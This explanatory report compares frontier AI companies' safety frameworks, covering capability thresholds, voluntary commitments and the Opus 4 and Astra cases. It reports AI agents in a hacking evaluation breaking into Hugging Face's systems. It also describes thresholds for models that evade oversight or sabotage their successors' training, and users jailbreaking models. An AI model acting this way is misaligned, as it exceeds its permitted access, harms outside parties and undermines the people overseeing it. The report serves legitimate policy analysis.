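# Frontier AI safety frameworks, catastrophic-risk language and the case for mandatory rules

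## What safety frameworks are and what is disputed about them

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company sets out how it will identify and manage the most severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are on the scale of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

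Most of the companies that publish such documents are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because this definition is relative, a company that was a frontier developer in 2023 can stop being one if it does not train more capable models.

Legislators have borrowed from the frameworks, notably in California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. People who want binding rules disagree about whether the companies' voluntary frameworks helped bring about such laws or weakened demand for stricter ones.

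The fullest comparison of the frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It covers the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and sorts their contents into nine elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need new safeguards | 9 |
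| Security of model weights | How it will stop thieves from taking the learned numbers that make up a model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop users from getting dangerous help from a model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold a model back from users | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will draw out a model's best performance, so that tests do not understate it | 7 |
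| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who, inside or outside the company, will check that it follows the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the document | 12 |

All twelve companies explained how they would change their frameworks. Eight explained when they would stop developing a model.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks center on the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a described level of ability, stated safeguards will be in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits until they are. The standard explanation is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic.

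Karnofsky's main example is a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who could use it. Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep experience in the field. The "if" condition is met when the model's advice would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

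The "then" must address two ways around a model's refusals. Users can sometimes jailbreak a model, meaning they talk it out of its restrictions with carefully written prompts, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. So the developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined person from extracting the advice, and it must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

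The promise appeals partly because people can agree to it while disagreeing about when, or whether, such a model will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away will expect expensive safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little beyond some tests.

It is hard to find out whether the "if" has come true. An ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and another only search engines and textbooks, and ask both to make and release a real weapon. Researchers can substitute laboratory work with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or test the model with exam questions in biology and chemistry, which is quick and much more common. The quick tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a useful adviser to a would-be attacker, but passing them does not show that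 a model would be useful. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests. Anthropic (2026) explained that the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, although the tests did not show that it was high. Some companies allow for this uncertainty with a buffer, introducing the safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near.

### How much harm, and which ability

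The word "threshold" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A harm threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of financial damage, above which a document classifies a harm as severe or catastrophic. A capability threshold is a description of what a model can do, and safeguards are triggered when a model reaches it.

Karnofsky's example contains both a capability threshold, the ability to guide a novice to a catastrophically damaging weapon, and a harm threshold, the level of damage that counts as catastrophic. He deliberately leaves that level open. In a note he offers only a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

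The scope of the commitment depends on that one word. If the bar is a hundred deaths, the commitment covers a wide range of chemical weapons, but if the bar is a million, it covers little besides a disease that spreads from person to person. A company could then release a model that helps with less deadly weapons without breaking its promise. The description of the novice and of the model's help would be the same in both cases.

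Companies tie their safeguards to capability because they can test for it before release, but can't observe harm until it has happened. A third option would be to limit risk itself. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a limit directly addresses what people care about, but these probabilities are very hard to estimate for AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

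### Where the frameworks came from

The idea originated at METR, then called ARC Evals. In 2023 its staff consulted several parties on what they called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means building ever more capable models. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, on 19 September 2023, and credited ARC Evals with the approach. The policy, as Anthropic (2023) described it, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later. The policy required the company to pause training temporarily if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures.

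METR published its own version a week later, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR said a good policy should name the test results that would mean it is unsafe to continue and the protections the developer needs before going further. The policy should also describe how the developer will catch early warnings, commit the developer to pausing if protections fall behind, and give outsiders a way to check. Besides biological weapons, METR's example of a danger was a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles without human help.

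METR also saw that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. It therefore suggested what amounts to a competitor clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In some scenarios, a developer might continue its work if it judged the risk from rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities openly that its work was no longer safe.

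OpenAI adopted a framework before the end of 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Governments then took up the idea, and on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories included the large American developers, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the full text, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies are to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. If no safeguard can keep the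 risk below the threshold, the company is not to develop or deploy the model.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had instead summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

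### What "voluntary" means

Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework, and the word "voluntary" also appears in the Seoul text. In practice, this means the company writes the document, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the terms.

The Seoul signatories agreed that thresholds should reflect input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. But the text includes no government veto, named inspector or penalty. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found the newer frameworks fuller but judged that they have "weak teeth" because some still lack genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

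Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but it includes some outside checking. Each year a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures, and in narrow circumstances independent reviewers must examine its published risk reports. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

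The main pressure on a company to keep its commitments is the embarrassment of breaking them. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this was the intention from the start. A company that has publicly tied a safeguard to safe development will work hard to avoid falling short of it, and staff who want the safeguard can point to the policy when a busy colleague has other priorities. Karnofsky led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, so he is describing a system he helped build.

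Anthropic's board must approve any amendment to the company's policy after consulting a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outsider has to agree. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023. In version 3.0, in February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The Seoul text permits such revisions if the company explains them publicly.

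Some laws now require developers to publish a safety framework. This compliance framework may be separate from a developer's voluntary one, as it is at Anthropic.

### Three claims about frameworks and law

Karnofsky is a leading advocate of the view that frameworks make it easier to legislate later. In 2023 he hoped that, if political will proved strong, legislators would treat company practice as a "floor" and require more. His best argument is that policymakers, in his experience, care enormously about whether a safety measure is feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and a measure that several companies already carry out has been shown to be feasible in this sense. METR made a similar argument in 2023 and added that regulators would be able to hire people who had run such systems. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, expressed the same view at Seoul, saying that the commitments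 help to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Karnofsky has since narrowed his argument. He now puts less weight on companies agreeing that an ambitious rule would be desirable, and more on their adopting measures that do not slow them down and that the law can later require of everyone.

He also allowed that if political will proved weak, voluntary practice might be the best that anyone could get. Critics of the frameworks go further and argue that voluntary practice can itself weaken political will for a mandatory rule, so that frameworks take the place of law. This effect is called forestalling. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett worked out its general form for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if firms voluntarily clean up somewhat, the remaining gain from a law may no longer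 justify the campaign. The firms then end up with a weaker standard than the law would have set. Critics of the AI frameworks add that publishing one can create an impression of safety that the company has not earned.

This worry reached the frameworks' designers within weeks. On 26 October 2023 METR revised its proposal after readers feared that it would seem to offer company policies as a good substitute for regulation. On the revised page, METR states that it does not intend the policies as a substitute, "now or in the future". A forum copy, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, appears to preserve the earlier wording, and its opening instead calls the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a researcher who supplied much of the idea's content, answered the same pushback in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*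 (2023) and also denied that voluntary policies could replace regulation. These denials do not settle whether the policies forestall regulation, because a policy can have that effect even if its designers wanted the opposite.

The remaining claim is that language about catastrophe serves the commercial or political interests of the companies that use it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made this accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was using fear-mongering in pursuit of regulatory capture, which is regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. The best argument for the claim is that rules against catastrophic risk tend to require testing, documentation and security staff, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb these fixed costs far more easily than a start-up can. The claim also has a commercial version,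 in which a warning that a product could be dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Either version could be true even if the warnings are accurate and the people who give them are sincere.

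## How companies define catastrophic harm and dangerous capability

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's latest version is 3.4, from July 2026. Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and Meta published its second version the same month. xAI's latest version dates from June 2026. OpenAI's latest version is the oldest of the five, from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the April 2025 version a few weeks later, in September 2026.

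### How much harm counts

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles lesser harms through other parts of its safety work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a far lower bar. It is OpenAI's compliance framework for Californian and European rules, and it covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, the bar in OpenAI's older, voluntary framework is at least forty times higher in deaths and two hundred times higher in dollars. A chemical attack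 that killed 300 people and injured few others would meet the new bar but fall well short of the older one. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ because it wants the voluntary framework to reflect its own evolving practice. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" by its plain meaning, without a number, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic leaves figures set by law, such as California's, to its compliance framework. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a footnote gives one benchmark, also used by Karnofsky, of whether they could do damage comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

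Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies a stricter process to "severe" harm than to "significant" harm, but its glossary defines neither word, so a reader cannot tell whether 300 deaths would count as severe or significant.

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control) and then works out threat scenarios, the ways each outcome could come about. In December 2025, xAI (2025) adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk as a minimum. In its newest framework, which follows the European Code of Practice, xAI (2026) uses "significance and severity thresholds" to decide whether to add a new kind of risk.

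A harm threshold mostly determines which dangers a company watches for. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if the risk passes five tests:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe in the sense above.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
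- The harm either strikes at once or is impossible to remedy.

The last test would exclude damage that builds up slowly enough for society to correct it, even if the total were enormous. Lowering the number in the third test could bring more areas into the framework, but it would not by itself change the capability threshold for biological weapons.

### Levels of capability

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each area it tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes a bottleneck on attacks, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical when it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.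 It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named its Astra model as the first to meet the Critical threshold.

When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it and must secure its weights during development. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

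OpenAI also tracks AI that speeds up AI research, and its thresholds for this include figures. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

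Google uses a different pair of levels. It sets each Critical Capability Level by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Since April 2026 it has also had Tracked Capability Levels, which cover weaker models that could still do significant harm. A model at a Critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that its risks are acceptably low, while at a Tracked level Google assesses the remaining risk without one. Google also sets alert thresholds a little below each Critical level to warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

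Google's safeguards against misuse apply only when it releases a model outside the company, except that for AI that can accelerate or automate AI research, they also cover high-risk uses inside the company. Google can develop a model further without these safeguards, provided it adequately secures the weights. It can meet that condition by matching the security that other companies apply to similar models. OpenAI's promise at the Critical level is therefore much more demanding, at least on paper.

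For each of its four thresholds, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind AI systems that work inside AI companies and could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

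The fourth threshold is automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would yield an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

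Anthropic's own plan and the recommendation for the industry differ most at this threshold. The plan mostly lists activities, including doing ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for threats, and having an outsider review reports. The recommendation lists results, which a company could fail to achieve even after completing all those activities. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

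Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of its threat scenarios. If so, Meta will deploy or develop the model only once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. In its 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which could exclude a model if attackers had another way to succeed. The newer wording also covers a model that makes an already possible attack considerably easier. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) fairly describes the revision as more rigorous on this point.

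### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Biological weapons are the best case for comparison because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have a threshold for them, and all three worry about people who could not make such a weapon without help.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
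| What the help achieves | They can create a known biological or chemical threat | Expected harm rises "at severe scale" | They are significantly more able to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI | None stated |
| What the company must do | Secure the weights to its High standard; have misuse safeguards before external release | Apply safeguards and write a safety case before external release; recommended security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters on dangerous requests |
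| Level above | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new agent, or the model could make a regulated or new one without human intervention | None | A well-resourced team could develop a new weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists |
| Level below | None | Tracked: a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | None |

Suppose a model could guide a novice to a known chemical agent that might kill a few hundred people. Under OpenAI's wording, the model would count as High, because the threshold refers to known threats and sets no minimum number of victims. At Google, it might reach only the Tracked level, which requires no safety case. At Anthropic, it might not cross any threshold, if the company judged that a few hundred deaths lacked "serious potential for catastrophic damages". However, OpenAI could miss such a model if it was good at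 chemistry but poor at biology, because the company prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as its indicator for chemical weapons as well.

The differences between the companies are larger for more capable models. If a model could let a team with several million dollars and a few recent PhDs design a pathogen worse than Covid-19, OpenAI would classify that capability as Critical and stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, and would send policymakers recommendations on how to detect and respond to such threats. It recommends further measures for the industry, including security at roughly the fourth level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, but it doesn't promise to reach that level itself.

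This model also would not trigger any of Anthropic's firm promises to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Google has no biological level above its existing one, which refers to low and medium resources. If Google regarded this team as well resourced, a model that helped only such teams would not reach that level.

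A third model might run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated pathogen without human help. OpenAI again treats this as Critical. Anthropic's higher threshold covers only novel weapons, so the model would fall under the lower one if it significantly helped people with basic training. Google would probably put it at its single Critical level. Anthropic and Google could then release the model with safeguards, while OpenAI would have to stop developing it until it had worked out what safeguards were enough.

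The point of comparison matters more as AI improves. If a company compared each new model with those already on the market, a series of small steps could exceed any level of danger without any one model making much difference. OpenAI prevents this by fixing its baseline at 2021, and Google does so by comparing its models with a world without generative AI. But when Google later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, in which case Google's own release adds little risk. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

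### Risks that the frameworks leave out

Outside biology and chemistry, the companies disagree even about which dangers belong in a framework.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical levels | Critical level | No threshold | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Shares a level with biological and chemical weapons | No threshold | Outside its three areas |
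| Persuasion and manipulation | Not included | Critical level, marked exploratory | No threshold | Outside its three areas |
| AI acting against human control | Mostly under research | Tracked level | One threshold | Covered |

Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks is the most consequential. Its framework contains no if-then commitment on hacking, so a model with the hacking ability that made Astra Critical at OpenAI would not, on that ground alone, cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds. Anthropic explains only that it wants the policy to cover the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its usage policy and other research address further concerns. The omission therefore does not mean that Anthropic ignores hacking.

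In its compliance framework, OpenAI explains that it leaves nuclear weapons under research because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and a builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. A company cannot fully study how much a model helps with such a project unless it works in a classified setting. This limit on testing is a good reason for not having a precise threshold, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. If OpenAI found that a model could give meaningful help, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

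OpenAI's first framework included a persuasion category, whose Critical threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society must deal with much of the problem but did not think that this excused OpenAI. His objection is strong for models at the old Critical threshold, because such a model could presumably recruit people for the attacks that OpenAI does track.

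OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its compliance framework, where it lists harmful manipulation as a risk and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, since many of the harms come from organized campaigns. Google also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has some defenses against it.

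### Words that carry the judgment

Much of each threshold's meaning depends on a single modifier. Anthropic's threshold requires that a model "significantly" help, OpenAI's that it give "meaningful" assistance, and Meta's that it "substantially" contribute. If novices completed a laboratory procedure in 15 percent of attempts with a model's advice and 10 percent without it, an evaluator could accurately report either that the model had raised their success rate by half or that 85 percent of attempts still failed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a figure that would settle whether such a result meets its threshold. Karnofsky's example of a 10 percent chance of success shows what such a figure could look like.

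A threshold that uses the phrase "cannot rule out" triggers safeguards while a company is still unsure whether a model is dangerous, instead of waiting until the company has shown that it is. Google uses the phrase to define its Tracked level for misalignment. A model reaches that level when its awareness of its situation and its ability to evade basic oversight mean that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, but OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". It did so with Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), about three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI chose this cautious reading, which its definition of Critical does not require.

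Anthropic's recommendations for the industry use a "strong argument" as the standard of safety. At the lower biological threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. Somebody must decide what increase is significant, and then how strong the argument is that no such increase will occur. Similarly, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk, and Google promises to reduce it to an "acceptable" level.

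Company officers make the decision in each case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision on release.

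### Why companies prefer descriptions to probabilities

Using a probability would remove some of this discretion. But there is no long record of biological attacks by novices with AI advisers, so companies would have to estimate the probability by combining guesses about how many people want to attack, how many would try, and how much the model would help them. Google concedes that even its present assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI states in its compliance framework that it estimates both the probability and severity of several risks, but the tiers it publishes there only describe in words what a model can do.

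Companies have also moved away from fixed test scores, though these are easier to produce than probabilities. In 2024, Anthropic stopped having its board approve evaluations in advance, because a test chosen beforehand could miss a new danger or indicate one too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often. It also dropped a rule that models should stay a fixed margin, measured in computing power, below a dangerous level, because the science could not support a precise margin. Later it stopped listing specific controls for future models, having come to consider such lists "overly rigid". Meta likewise has no fixed set of tests for every model, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is designed for "flexibility and durability" so that the company can adopt better methods as they mature.

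xAI tried the alternative. METR found that xAI and the start-up Magic relied on numerical benchmarks more than most companies did. In August 2025 xAI promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The critic ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, replied that MASK had "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI has since replaced that framework. The episode supports the other companies' caution about numbers, because anyone could check whether xAI had met the target and meeting it would have shown very little about catastrophic risk.

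Automated research is the main exception, and companies put figures on it because they can observe the pace of their own work. But Anthropic has revised its definition repeatedly. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research dramatically faster while other factors kept overall progress level, because the aim is to detect runaway acceleration. It admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

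Descriptions also suit the companies, which can decide what their own words require, but they make violations harder for outsiders to prove. If an xAI model had been dishonest on 60 percent of the MASK questions, anyone could have seen that releasing it broke the company's rule. When Anthropic judges its own argument to be strong, a critic can dispute the judgment but cannot show that Anthropic has broken a promise. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough, possibly under national regulation.

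## What companies did when thresholds came near

A company has to do little to keep a commitment tied to a capability threshold until one of its models comes near that threshold. This happened to Anthropic with biological weapons in May 2025 and to OpenAI with hacking in August 2026. Both companies added safeguards before they had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Both have also rewritten their frameworks. Those revisions matter as much as the decisions to add safeguards, because a rule binds a company only loosely if the company can change it before it becomes hard to follow.

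### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Under Anthropic's old policy, each AI Safety Level had a standard of protection. The level 3 standard (ASL-3) covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the standard also covered any model the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

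Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but Anthropic could not say the same of its next top model, Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did better on tasks such as acquiring a virus, and expert testers found its behavior more concerning. Some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 standard but could not rule it out. It therefore released the model with ASL-3 protections, which it might remove if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It released a sister model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 protections.

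Anthropic called the step precautionary, but by its own summary of the policy, it could release Opus 4 without that step only if it could show that the model was well below the threshold. It was already building the safeguards in October 2024. It had made its real choice before Opus 4, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, when it decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary.

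The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's restrictions across many questions, because its advisers thought someone planning an attack would need help over a long period. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered three other kinds.

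To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Weights are very large files, so the limit might give the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to narrow what this security had to achieve. The policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a foreign state's control from the threats the security had to stop. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who decided alone to steal the weights. The company described this as a minor revision. Karnofsky, who was advising Anthropic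 on the policy, thinks that stopping such employees was never realistic in the time available. That may well be true, but it means that Anthropic met its security standard on time partly by making the standard easier. On the day of the release, a forum post criticised the company under the title *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

The protections have stayed in place, and in February 2026 Anthropic judged that they had been feasible at reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes that without the policy the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks. But Anthropic never resolved the original doubt. The large laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

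Anthropic handled a similar doubt about automated research differently. Its policy had a threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Two weeks later it adopted version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped both the threshold and the requirement for an affirmative case.

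### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is stronger than anything in Anthropic's policy today. But when OpenAI made this promise in April 2025, it did not define the safeguards that would let work resume, and it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic pointed out this gap and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

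The first test came soon after a serious accident. In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used an unreleased model other than Astra. OpenAI paused some training and was still tightening its research environments when early results for Astra came in.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
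|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra; paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold; said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
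| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking capabilities before. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

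OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, while Anthropic was still uncertain about biology after nine months. The difference is largely due to what each company can test. OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark of known software flaws, and the model scored 100 percent. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

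In tests led by experts, Astra also wrote a web page that could take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened it. A working attack on real software is direct evidence of the dangerous ability, but nobody can run the equivalent test with a biological weapon.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It stopped some work on Astra and reported on 18 August that a significant number of tasks involving the model remained paused, but other training and testing continued under the new rules. OpenAI did not "halt further development" if that means stopping all of it. However, the promise applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September, when it also judged the safeguards sufficient. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI released Astra without first publishing a Critical standard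 or a revised framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the existing framework dated from 2023.

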